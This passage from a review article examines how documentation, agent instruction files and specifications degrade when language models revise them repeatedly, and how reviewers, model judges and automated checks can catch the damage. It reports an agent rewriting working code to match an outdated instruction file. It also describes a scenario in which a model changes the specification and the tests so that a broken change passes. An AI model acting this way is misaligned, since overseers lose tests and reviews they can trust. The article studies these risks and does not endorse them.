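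Most of those false alarms occur because README updates are rare, accompanying fewer than 1 percent of pull requests. If 1 percent of pull requests needed a README update and the tool caught half of those, wrongly flagging just 1.3 percent of the rest would make 72 percent of its warnings wrong. Some apparent false alarms were correct. In a follow-up on 20 projects, 21.5 percent of the warnings examined pointed to updates that developers had overlooked, or 6.1 percent on the strictest reading.

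### What developers do with agents' edits

Coding agents also edit documentation during ordinary work. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) found that 41.5 percent of 33,097 pull requests by agents changed documentation. When an agent changed code and documentation in separate commits, the code came first in 82.5 percent of cases. Gao and Chen also examined 557 recorded working sessions and never saw an agent explicitly check code against a document, although they couldn't see comparisons in a model's internal reasoning.

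Maintainers accepted 81.1 percent of the closed pull requests that touched documentation, but acceptance doesn't show that anyone read the text closely. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) looked for later corrections in 119 files that a person had edited after an agent. In 41 of them, the person deleted nothing. In the 102 files where the agent had added at least as many lines as the person deleted, an average of 86.8 percent of the agent's added lines remained.

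According to the paper's introduction, developers accept 86.8 percent of agents' edits, but the introduction does not mention the 17 files in which people deleted more lines than the agent had added. The method also compares numbers of lines without tracing which ones people deleted, so some of the deleted lines may have been older text. A file with no deletions may have been good, or nobody may have read it carefully.

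### Instruction files for coding agents

Many projects now keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It typically describes the folders, gives the commands for running tests, and sets rules for new code. Agents load it at the start of every session, so an error in it can influence all the work that follows, as with a wiki that serves as an agent's memory. Agents also revise these files. In Gao and Chen's collection, 692 pull requests by agents changed an AGENTS.md file.

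Studies disagree about how actively people and agents maintain agent instruction files. *Agent READMEs* (2025) studied 2,303 files and concluded that developers keep them up to date much as they do configuration files. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) found only one recorded change for 40.4 percent of the 448 files whose history they followed. Their data came from a collection of agents' pull requests, so edits that people made directly would be missing. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) uses the term "init fossilization" for a file that an agent generates once and nobody reviews again.

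Changes to instruction files are usually additions. In Shanto and colleagues' data, the typical update to an AGENTS.md file deleted nothing. This protects the existing wording from drift but also leaves outdated lines in place.

Projects that use several agents often have several instruction files, which can diverge. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and found that 16.1 percent differed in their guidance. In a location-tracking application, for example, one file required the program Prettier for checking the formatting of JavaScript code, and the other required Biome. Some differences were probably intentional, since half of the pairs applied to different parts of a project.

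The most detailed measurements of accuracy come from Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*. They extracted 41,090 claims about where files and folders are and checked them against the projects. Their program couldn't find 5.3 percent of the paths. A review of a sample showed that 42 percent of these were real errors and the rest were things like made-up examples, which gives an error rate of

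0.053 × 0.42 = 2.2 percent

The rate for READMEs was similar, at 3.5 percent. Slightly more than half of the errors in instruction files had been there from the start. When a change to the code made a correct claim stale, someone fixed the claim in 61 percent of cases, usually in the same commit. The unfixed claims had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

About a quarter of the instruction files showed signs that an agent had helped create them. The program failed to find 4.9 percent of the paths in these files and 5.5 percent in the others, so the agents' files did not appear less accurate. But many agent commits leave no visible sign, and the comparison is based on who created a file, not who revised it later.

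Ghimire and Damian's study comes closest to testing cumulative distortion in software documentation, because it follows the same files from commit to commit. However, it doesn't separate model revisions from human ones, and checking paths can't reveal a lost hedge or condition. None of these studies can show whether repeated model maintenance makes documentation less accurate, because none follows the same documents through many model revisions and compares each version with an approved baseline.

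### Whether the files help, and what happens when they are wrong

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 438 programming tasks with and without instruction files. The files didn't significantly change how many tasks the agents solved, but they raised the cost by more than 20 percent. On the 138 tasks where developers had written a file, agents did significantly better with that file than with a model-written one, though neither differed significantly from no file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no benefit in three Python projects, but its results don't rule out an effect smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points.

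An instruction file can affect how an agent works even if it doesn't help the agent solve more tasks. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) studied three real instructions that had become outdated. One, a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed, remained in the file through 2 later edits. The other two remained through 4 and 13. A recent edit is therefore poor evidence that the rest of a file is current.

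The researchers asked agents to fix bugs in these projects. In 78 of 80 runs with the old test command, the agents used it. The command ran no tests, but because of the way the agents shortened its output, the computer reported success. The agents usually noticed and found the right folder within a few steps, and they fixed nearly every bug. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra steps per run. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would have to work around the same mistake. (Nobody had asked them to correct it.)

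A wrong folder path is relatively harmless because it eventually causes an error, but an outdated coding rule may cause none. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), two agents added features to 40 small projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. The agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file.

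The other agent, Codex CLI, went further in 20 of its 80 runs and rewrote existing code to match the outdated file. Xu and Wu then restored the project's original tests, a sensible precaution because an agent that changes the code may change the tests too. The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 cases.

### When a model can change both the specification and the code

When a manual doesn't match a program, it's usually safe to correct the manual, since its purpose is to describe the program. A specification sets out what the program should do, so a mismatch may mean that the code is wrong. Changing the specification to match faulty code can erase the requirement.

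In an invented example, the specification for a program that exchanges files with a server includes this sentence:

> The client must cancel a request after 30 seconds, except for file uploads, which have no time limit.

The code sets a 30-second limit on requests, and a separate branch removes that limit for uploads. An automated test sends an ordinary request to a server that never answers and confirms that the client cancels it after 30 seconds, but no test covers a long upload.

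Suppose a developer asks a model to stop a slow report from failing, and the model raises the time limit in the code to 60 seconds. The test for that limit now fails, so the developer learns of the change. If the model also writes 60 seconds in the specification, the code and specification agree again, but the test still fails. That warning disappears only if the model changes the test too.

Suppose a specification includes an exception for large uploads, and the code has a branch that handles them. Some weeks later, someone asks a model to simplify the code, and it deletes that branch. The test still passes because it covers only ordinary requests. A tool that compares the specification with the code would detect the missing exception. But if the tool is built to treat the code as correct, it will delete the exception from the specification too. The specification, code and test will then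 agree, even though large uploads fail.

| What the model changes | Test of ordinary requests | Comparison of specification and code |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the code | Fails | Finds a mismatch |
| Limit in the code and specification | Fails | Finds nothing |
| Limit in the code, specification and test | Passes | Finds nothing |
| Upload exception in the code | Passes | Finds a mismatch |
| Upload exception in the code and specification | Passes | Finds nothing |

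A test with a slow upload would catch the lost exception, as long as the model couldn't edit the test. Models copied Python almost perfectly in DELEGATE-52, but accurate copying wouldn't prevent this error, because the model removes the branch as a deliberate edit.

*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes the more familiar failure, in which an agent changes the code, nobody updates the specification, and the tests still pass. It proposes blocking any change that leaves the code and specification inconsistent, which would stop the fourth change in the table but not the fifth. *SpecForge* (2026) has an agent repeatedly rewrite specifications and judges them by whether code generated from them passes a set of tests. This protects whatever the tests cover, but an agent could drop the upload exception without lowering the score.

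Never letting models change a specification would cause other problems. *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for building operating systems with agents, has an agent strengthen the specification when writing or reviewing the code reveals a missing constraint. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) argues that the usual danger in research software is the reverse of drift, where a model keeps improving code for a goal the researchers should have revised.

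Ghimire and Damian's data include cases in which changing a document to match the code would have been a mistake. They also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them when they were written. Some of these rules described a goal. One project's file had a rule against agents importing a particular design library, because the team was removing it. The code had 132 such imports when the rule was added and 74 at the end of the study. A tool that treated the code as correct would have deleted the rule while the team was still removing the library.

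Xu and Wu's solution to outdated instruction files has the same limitation. They added a sentence telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. In their projects, whenever the two conflicted, the file was outdated. If the code had broken a valid requirement, agents following that sentence would have continued the mistake.

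### Fewer stale pages or more unnoticed rewrites

The case for using models is strongest for names, paths, version numbers and commands. People leave these wrong for years, and software can check many of them against the code. Baek and colleagues' tool examined each commit for less than one cent on average. If a model gets one of these details wrong, the mistake also has a fair chance of causing an error that someone will notice.

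Exceptions, reasons and requirements are riskier to let a model maintain, because a reader can't tell from the current page that one is missing. A model may remove an exception while updating a version number, whereas a stale page would still contain it.

The risk is greater when a model rewrites the whole file, which Gao and colleagues also oppose because it gives the maintainer more to review. Shanto and colleagues' results suggest how much a regenerated file could lose. They had GPT-4o mini write instruction files and compared 278 sections with what developers had written on the same topics. Of these, 19.4 percent fully preserved the developers' intent, 61.2 percent partly preserved it, and the rest were missing. The partial matches often got the general purpose right but left out individual requirements or conditions. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini, which is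 old and small, but they would still have to guess any requirement that appears only in the file they are replacing.

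## Which instructions and editing methods reduce the damage?

People who use a model to revise a document can choose the instruction, the temperature, how much of the text the model writes out, and whether it starts from the last version or from older material. Researchers have tested all of these choices, but often with only a single edit.

### Stricter instructions

Mohamed and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translate 30 news articles under three prompts. The simplest was only a request for a translation. The second, from their main experiments, also included an instruction to preserve all the original meaning. The strictest included instructions not to add, omit or modify any detail, and to stay as close as possible to the original tone and style. The model preserved more facts under stricter prompts. They show this only as curves on a chart, so the size of the benefit is hard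 to state.

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts one after another: preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and don't change how certain the text sounds. With all three, the share of research findings whose certainty changed, averaged over five models, fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent in paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent in news rewrites. Since they always added the instructions in the same order, the results don't show what the third would achieve alone.

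A vaguer instruction may not help. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, most of the models drew broad conclusions more often. The study used older models and measured the scope of claims instead of their certainty, but it seems plausible that models follow "don't change the certainty" more easily than "be accurate", because the first instruction specifies what to leave unchanged.

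The first two of Belem and colleagues' instructions reduced rises and falls in certainty about equally. The third reduced rises more than falls, leaving them almost equally common. In the paraphrases, the share of findings that became more certain fell from 26.7 to 19.4 percent, while the share that became less certain (calculated by subtracting these figures from the totals) fell only from 23.9 to 20.7 percent. The average certainty of a page would therefore hardly change, but two findings in five would still have become more or less certain.

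If a rewrite overstates one claim and understates another, the page's average level of certainty may stay the same, but both claims are now wrong. Suppose a manual says that a worn seal "may" leak and that mixing two hydraulic fluids "will" damage the pump. If a rewrite swaps the two verbs, a technician who looks up the fluids will read only that mixing them "may" damage the pump, and the overstatement about the seal does nothing to correct that.

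Some of the remaining 40 percent is probably noise from the model judge. A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested these instructions only on single rewrites, not on the five-step chains, so it's unclear whether the instructions slow the build-up of certainty or only reduce the first jump.

### Temperature

Mohamed and colleagues also ran the French translation chains at five temperatures. With the temperature close to zero, the share of supported facts dropped slightly in the first two passes and then held steady. At 1.0, the share fell fastest and was still falling at the end.

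One article was about fines that UEFA, European football's governing body, imposed after crowds booed the national anthems before a match between Ireland and England. After 100 passes at the lowest temperature, the text still included the fines and the booing. In the text produced at 0.75, UEFA had "sanctioned" the two associations because somebody deemed the anthems themselves offensive. At 1.0, the text no longer included the anthems, only "incidents" before the match.

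By contrast, certainty distortion rose by 9 to 20 percent, depending on the model, when Belem and colleagues made their models always choose the most likely word. Most of the additional changes made claims sound more certain.

Both results can hold, because lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, including in its mistakes. If p is the probability of a candidate word, temperature T changes it to

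p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all candidates)

In an invented example, a model paraphrasing the sensor specification assigns a probability of 99 percent to the correct figure, 4.5, and 1 percent to a wrong one. Elsewhere in the sentence, it assigns 55 percent to "reports" and 45 percent to "may report".

| Temperature | Chance of the wrong figure | Chance of losing "may" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 55% |
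| 0.5 | 0.01% | 60% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature prevents rare mistakes in copying numbers, which matters over a long chain of revisions. But if the model slightly prefers a more confident wording, a low temperature makes it choose that wording almost every time.

This explanation fits both sets of results, though neither team tested it. The experiments also differ in the number of rewrites. At temperature zero, the same text and instruction should produce the same output, so once a rewrite leaves the text unchanged, later rewrites should too. That would explain why the facts in the football article stopped changing. Belem and colleagues measured only one rewrite at temperature zero, so certainty might also level off after an initial jump if the rewriting continued. A low temperature looks like the better choice for a table of limits or doses, but it may be the worse one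 for a page full of hedges.

### Targeted edits and basic tools

Four GPT models did worse on DELEGATE-52 when Laban and colleagues gave them tools, scoring about six points lower on average after ten round trips. This is surprising because tools that allow targeted edits should reduce the damage, since the model never rewrites the text outside the edit.

| Model | One round trip, no tools | One round trip, tools | Ten round trips, no tools | Ten round trips, tools |
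|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 89.2 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 83.2 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The tools let a model read files, write files and run code, but included no command for replacing a passage. To change one passage and leave the rest of a file alone, a model had to write a small program. Much of the tool use was still whole rewriting. GPT 5.4 made 45 percent of its edits with code and 49 percent by writing out files, while GPT 4.1 used code for only 10 percent.

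When the models used tools, they were also still rewriting whole documents, but under harder conditions. They called tools about 8 to 12 times per task and took in two to five times as much text as they did without tools. Models tend to make more mistakes as their input grows. The tasks also left little room for small edits. Splitting a ledger by category affects every entry, and Laban and colleagues had excluded tasks that a short program could complete.

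Most of the extra loss with tools appeared in the first round trip. After that, the three GPT 5 models lost about as many points with tools as without them, and only GPT 4.1 fell much further behind. The experiment is fair evidence that giving a model file access isn't enough, but we can infer little from it about an agent that has a proper replacement command and a request to correct one figure.

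### Tests that also check the rest of the document

Three benchmarks from 2026 check whether an edit leaves the surrounding material intact. They use newer models or better tools than the DELEGATE-52 experiment, but mostly test one request at a time.

*DocOps* has 210 tasks on spreadsheets, Word files, slides and PDFs. An agent passes only if it makes the requested changes and preserves specified content that those changes shouldn't affect. Pass rates varied widely with the tools available. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8 percent of the tasks with a fixed set of document commands and 52.4 percent when it could use a command line. It passed 67.1 percent, the best result of all, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with written guides to each file format. An agent can fail a task by leaving the work unfinished or by damaging other content, so the low score for the fixed commands doesn't mean that they harmed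 documents more.

The guides themselves made less difference. Without them, GPT-5.5 still had a pass rate of 64.8 percent in Codex. The guides raised one open model's pass rate by 7.1 points in Claude Code and lowered another's by 3.8 points in Codex.

Some of the failures in *DocOps* would cause trouble only later. In one spreadsheet, the agent left plausible fixed values where the task required formulas. A sheet like that can look correct until the next person changes an input and the total doesn't update.

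*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks for hidden faults of this kind in 642 editing cases for Microsoft Word. For example, an agent fails if it types bullet characters instead of creating a list. The page looks right, but Word won't treat the lines as a list in later edits. Claude Opus 5, working in Claude Code, passed 87.1 percent of the cases. Three people who did the same tasks averaged 82.8 percent.

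Changes in the wrong place were rare. Opus 5 produced 59 valid documents that failed a check, and Park and colleagues classified 6.8 percent of these as changes to the wrong target and 1.7 percent as changes nobody had requested. Together, these were five cases out of 642, or 0.8 percent. The true rate may be higher, since the benchmark checks only selected properties of the surrounding content, and its small artificial documents contain little that an agent could damage by accident.

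If each edit carried an independent risk of 0.8 percent, the cumulative risk over a hundred edits would be about 54 percent. The problem is still much smaller than in DELEGATE-52, where 14 percent of GPT 5.4's relays had a critical failure in the first round trip. The tasks in *WordEval* are far easier, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from smaller edits.

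### When the untouched text becomes wrong

Targeted edits can also introduce errors because they leave the rest of the document unchanged. If an engineer has a model change a sensor's threshold from 4.5 V to 4.2 V in one section, a table elsewhere may still give 4.5 V, which makes the specification inconsistent.

*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this problem. The system first divides a document into units such as paragraphs, tables and figures, then maps the connections between them with a model's help. The map records explicit references ("see Table 2"), units that depend on a definition given elsewhere, units contained in larger ones, and units on related topics. For each edit, the system retrieves the target unit and those connected to it, starting with explicit references, up to about 1,500 tokens. After the edit, programs check that references still point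 to something in the document and that the terminology is consistent.

The researchers compared this with giving the model the full document and letting it change only the target section. Across 1,900 test cases and six models, the average consistency score rose from about 56 to 76 percent. Removing the connections and retrieving text by similarity alone lowered the score to 62 percent. Keeping the map but showing the model the whole document gave 68 percent, so the extra text seems to have distracted the model. Similarly, removing irrelevant files raised the final scores in DELEGATE-52.

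The benchmark includes 160 cases with three to five dependent edits in a row, on which the system's consistency was 86 percent. It scored lowest, at 54 percent, on moving and renumbering sections. Consistency here means that references, terms and numbering fit together, so a document can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, changing a table to match a mistaken threshold would improve the score.

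A maintainer therefore has to accept some risk either way, because a model can distort any extra passage it updates for consistency. A sensible compromise would be to have the model list the affected passages and then edit each one separately.

### Separate entries

A document can also be divided in advance so that no single edit covers all of it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) gives an example in which the notes an agent kept for itself collapsed in one rewrite, and it favours keeping such notes as separate entries that the system can add or change one at a time. A bad rewrite can then ruin one entry without shortening the rest.

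Several other results support this. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.4 preserved short documents much better than long ones, and in the chains of summaries, an argument kept more of its terms when it was the only one in the text. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had models condense records of completed tasks into written lessons. The lessons were more useful when a model condensed each type of task separately. When one update mixed several types, the model sometimes merged advice that didn't belong together, or dropped the condition under which a lesson applied, much as the sensor specification lost its threshold.

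Separation doesn't guarantee good content, however. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* on tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, agents completed 65 percent of the tasks using the method's notes, 66 percent with no notes, and 73 percent with the raw records of earlier attempts. When the method had access to correct solutions, agents using its notes completed 76 percent. The quality of the entries' content evidently mattered more than their format.

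In a manual or wiki, short entries also make contradictions easier to miss, because a model may edit one entry without the conflicting entry in its context. Short entries work best with something like the map of connections described above.

### Rebuilding from the sources

All the methods so far start from the latest version of the text. Zhang and colleagues tested having a model go back to the original material instead. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any notes. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. They then gave the model the correct solutions and had it write notes in two ways, either from all the solutions in a single pass or by updating its existing notes after each puzzle.

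With the notes from a single pass, GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 puzzles after 50 rounds. With the updated notes, it solved only 10 by the tenth round. The information was the same and correct in both cases, so the damage must have come from how the model processed it. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten complete runs, accuracy averaged 58.5 percent without notes and 38.5 percent with notes the model had updated over ten rounds.

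A good starting text didn't prevent the decline. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote the initial notes for a set of simulated household tasks, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano then repeatedly updated them from the same records. The notes became less useful to all three models that used them. A company that pays for a careful first draft and then leaves the upkeep to a cheap model could have the same problem.

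The effect was milder in newer models. When GPT-5.5 could freely inspect, revise and delete its own notes, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from 78 to 80 percent, then fell to 68 percent by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 percent, then fell to 48 percent, still 8 points above where it started.

These experiments measure how much notes help a model solve problems, not how faithful the notes are to their sources. An accurate summary can still be unhelpful, and a model that can already solve a puzzle may do worse with notes because they distract it. But comparing the two ways of writing notes isolates the effect of repeated updating better than most of the evidence on wikis or manuals.

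Rebuilding doesn't have to happen at every revision. Lam and colleagues propose letting a model update its working text freely and correcting that text at intervals against a log that nobody can alter. Their upper bound on drift, T × ε after T updates, then becomes about

N × ε + r

where ε is the largest error that one update can add, N is the number of updates between corrections, and r is whatever error remains after a correction. With ε at half a percentage point, 200 revisions could cost up to 100 points of fidelity, while a correction every 20 revisions would keep the loss below 10 points plus r. Lam and colleagues derive this result from assumptions and didn't test it.

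Whether rebuilding is worthwhile depends on the size of r. Writing a page afresh from its sources is also a rewrite, and in many of the transmission chains the first rewrite did the most damage. If a rebuild does 4 points of damage and an ordinary revision does 0.2 (both invented figures), rebuilding makes sense only after more than 20 revisions.

These methods also have practical drawbacks. As Zhang and colleagues point out, original records keep growing, and eventually they are too long to process in one pass. A rebuilt page may have new wording everywhere, so a reviewer can't just read the lines that changed. It can also lose corrections that people made only on the page, as in Karpathy's design. Lam and colleagues warn that a system that rejects whatever conflicts with established facts may also reject real changes, such as a new threshold after the manufacturer replaces a component.

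A specification may have no separate source to return to, because it is the record of what people decided. The nearest equivalent would be to keep an approved baseline and the exact text of every approved change. For the thirtieth revision, a model would then receive the baseline and all 30 changes instead of version 29. It could still make mistakes applying them, but it would not carry over mistakes from the previous 29 versions. None of these experiments tested this on a reference document.

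## What should reviewers compare, and how much can they catch?

No tested instruction or editing method removes all the damage, so someone still has to check documents that models revise. Editing software usually shows a reviewer the new version next to the previous one, with the differences highlighted to approve or reject.

Comparing each revision only with the one before it can miss accumulated errors. If a reviewer misses an error, it appears in both versions at the next comparison, so the software no longer highlights it. Changes that each look acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a pump manual gives a maximum pressure of 4.46 bar, which one revision rounds to 4.5 and a later one rounds to 5. Each step follows the usual rounding rule, but 4.46 rounded directly to the nearest whole number is 4. A technician who relies on the manual could now run the pump 12 percent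 above its limit.

Reviewers who compare the current version with an approved baseline will see 4.46 next to 5, however many revisions came between them. Highlighting changed words won't help much, because after a few rounds of restyling nearly every word may differ. It is more practical to list the baseline's claims, with their numbers, conditions and hedges, and look for each one in the current version. Reviewers also have to look for claims that the baseline doesn't contain, such as the invented claim that the sensor is waterproof.

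If the manufacturer lowers the limit to 4.2 bar, someone must check the new figure and enter it in the baseline, or every later comparison will flag it. Making the latest version the new baseline would be easier, but it would also approve any errors in that version.

### A specification with 200 claims

In this invented example, a specification has 200 claims, and each revision damages 0.5 percent of those still intact, or about one claim. If reviewers catch and repair a share c of the new damage each time, the expected number of wrong claims after n revisions is

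200 × (1 − (1 − 0.005 × (1 − c))ⁿ)

Without review, about 19 claims are wrong after 20 revisions. If reviewers compare each version with the previous one and catch 70 percent of the damage, about 6 are wrong.

Reviewers could also check the whole specification against the baseline every five revisions. If that check finds every error, the expected number of wrong claims returns to zero each time and never exceeds 1.5. The table is based on a full check that also finds only 70 percent of the errors present.

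| Review | Wrong claims after 5 revisions | Wrong claims after 20 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 19.1 |
| Each change against the previous version | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Full check against the baseline every five revisions | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Four full checks leave fewer errors than twenty reviews of single changes. Reviewers who look only at single changes have one chance to catch each error, while those who compare the document with the baseline can catch it in any later check. An error from the first revision has only a 0.8 percent chance (0.3⁴) of getting past all four full checks. However, if nobody reviews the single changes, readers see more errors between full checks. About 7 claims would be wrong just before the last one.

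The calculation assumes that every claim is equally likely to become wrong, that a wrong claim stays wrong until a reviewer repairs it, and that reviewers never damage a correct one. The baseline also has to be right and up to date.

The most doubtful assumption is that each check has an independent 70 percent chance of finding an error. Reviewers who miss an error because it is hard to see will probably miss it again. In the worst case, no reviewer can see 30 percent of the damage, the baseline checks find nothing new, and the 0.6 in the table goes back up to 5.9. But damage that builds up in small steps should get easier to see against the baseline, since "are present" differs more from "could be" than from "may be present". The real figure is probably between 0.6 and 5.9.

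The averages also don't show how unevenly the damage is distributed. In DELEGATE-52, most of the loss came from a few large failures, so an average of 6 wrong claims per specification could mean that most specifications have hardly any and a few have dozens.

### How well model judges detect damage

A model judge can compare two versions faster than a person can check 200 claims by hand, but GPT 5.4 did this poorly when Laban and colleagues tested it, as the first section described. In the harder half of their sample, its rank correlation with the parsed scores was 0.47, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. Simple measures of shared words and characters, which are free to run, reached about 0.40. The judge's correlation was 0.63 on the full sample, which included documents that had obviously lost or gained a lot of text. A judge that gives the whole document one score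 is therefore reasonably good at detecting a missing chapter but poor at detecting a wrong figure.

Reviewers do better with a more specific question, but the size of the change matters a great deal. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 short passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent water" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether each altered passage still meant the same as the original. They then judged a version in which another model had reworded everything except the altered sentence, first without a checklist and then with one that covered qualifications, frequency, scope and causes. The table gives the share of passages that each judge wrongly approved.

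| Judge | Planted change alone | Planted change in a reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Every judge approved planted changes more often when the surrounding text was also reworded, and no judge rejected a reworded passage after approving the same planted change alone. Judges sometimes approved changes they had detected. DeepSeek accepted a passage in which "often" had become "always", even though its explanation mentioned the "minor" shift. With the checklist, it rejected the same passage because of that shift.

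The checklist takes almost no extra work and is the most useful practical result here, but it may lead reviewers to reject good edits. The only harmless edits in the test were heading changes, and GLM rejected about one in ten of them when using the checklist. Kaliutau didn't test how often the judges would reject faithful paraphrases. The experiment also used fairly small models and a single rewrite.

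Adding another judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 30 percent of errors will both miss only 9 percent if their mistakes are independent, but 30 percent if they miss the same errors. All four judges in the table became more lenient under the same conditions, so their mistakes are probably not independent. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of edits to research papers, a model from a second company agreed with the first model on 86.6 percent of 1,323 items. The paper correctly calls this a measure of consistency, because two models can agree and both be wrong.

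Models find even fewer errors when they review a whole paper. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models found 12.1 percent of known errors in scientific papers when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2 percent when told to verify the content. With the ordinary prompt, neither found any of the cases in which the text reversed a trend. Both models are fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

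### Numbers that a program can recompute

For numbers, an ordinary program can replace the judge. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) requires a model writing a research paper to attach a few lines of code to every number it adds or changes. The code calculates the value from the raw data, and a program compares the result with the number in the text. The program also rejects code that simply contains the printed value.

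Researchers planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had models revise the papers. When the main model could choose whether to run a check, as many errors remained as with no check. When the check ran automatically after every edit, none of the planted errors survived. This was also true of two other models and of a model told to keep the results favourable. Blocking bad edits worked no better than reporting them and leaving the model to fix them.

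Model reviewers were much less effective because they noticed the errors but barely lowered their scores. When five numbers in a paper were wrong, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. A team that accepts any revision with a high enough score would therefore let these errors through, so the reviewer's comments are more useful than its score.

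Recomputing a number can't show whether the sentence describes it correctly. If the code counts 14 data series but only 12 are distinct, a sentence that says "14 distinct series" would still pass the check. Recomputing also can't detect when a revision drops the word "may". And it requires the raw data, which an engineer may have for a bench test but an encyclopaedia editor rarely has.

### How well people check a model's work

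Most studies of people checking AI output come from medicine, and their results conflict. According to the review *For the record*, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists judged that 6.5 percent of a model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. Cardiologists who worked with the model usually spotted them, and together they made fewer errors overall.

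These doctors could compare the text with the patient's case, but someone approving a wiki edit may have only the previous version. *For the record* also notes that omissions are particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. This is another reason to work from a list of the baseline's claims, where a missing claim shows up as an unticked line.

Trust can also make experts worse at tasks they normally do well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

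A reviewer of AI edits may well go through a similar sequence to someone reading X-rays. Most round trips in DELEGATE-52 did almost no damage, so a person checking them would see many good edits before a bad one. The size of the effect doesn't carry over from X-rays, because reading an image is different from comparing two texts.

Fluent text may also invite lighter checking. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers changed about 63 fewer characters when editing AI-generated abstracts than when editing human-written ones. They were also more confident in their edits to the AI-generated abstracts when they didn't know who had written the text. They found these abstracts more readable, so they may have had less to fix. People with doctorates edited the AI text more heavily. The results don't show whether anyone missed an error.

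Better tools can help reviewers catch errors. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested an editor that warns users when a model's suggestion may contain a factual error, helps them verify it, and records which text came from the model. People using these features detected and avoided three times as many factual errors as people without them. The study concerned errors in single suggestions, not in a document that had already been revised many times.

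### Large and small changes

Programmers show an effect similar to the one Kaliutau found in model judges. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers found fewer defects in large code changes than in small ones. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 47 percent of developers said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 60 percent said this had become more common since people began writing code with AI. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies disagree on whether AI-written changes are larger or smaller than human ones, even when they use the same data.

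Small edits may also be more faithful to begin with. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* reports that when a model polished whole papers, none of the 28 rewrites passed the study's checks, because they had changed the papers' hedges, their qualified claims of novelty, or the distinction between what the work had achieved and what it was intended to achieve. After the study switched to editing one paragraph at a time, 70.5 percent of the edits in its main comparison passed. A paragraph has fewer claims that can fail than a paper does, so these pass rates don't show a lower error rate per claim.

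It makes sense for maintainers to keep factual changes separate from style changes. When a revision updates one threshold and also rewords the page, the reviewer has to find the new threshold among hundreds of differences instead of checking a single change. But splitting a rewrite into twenty small steps and comparing each only with the previous one would bring back the problem of double rounding, where small errors add up.

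### Wikipedia editions that hold edits for approval

*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of approval before publication. It covers 17 language editions of Wikipedia that had introduced FlaggedRevs, a system that holds edits by new or unregistered users in a queue. Readers see the last approved version until a trusted volunteer accepts, corrects or reverts the edit. Edits by trusted users are published immediately.

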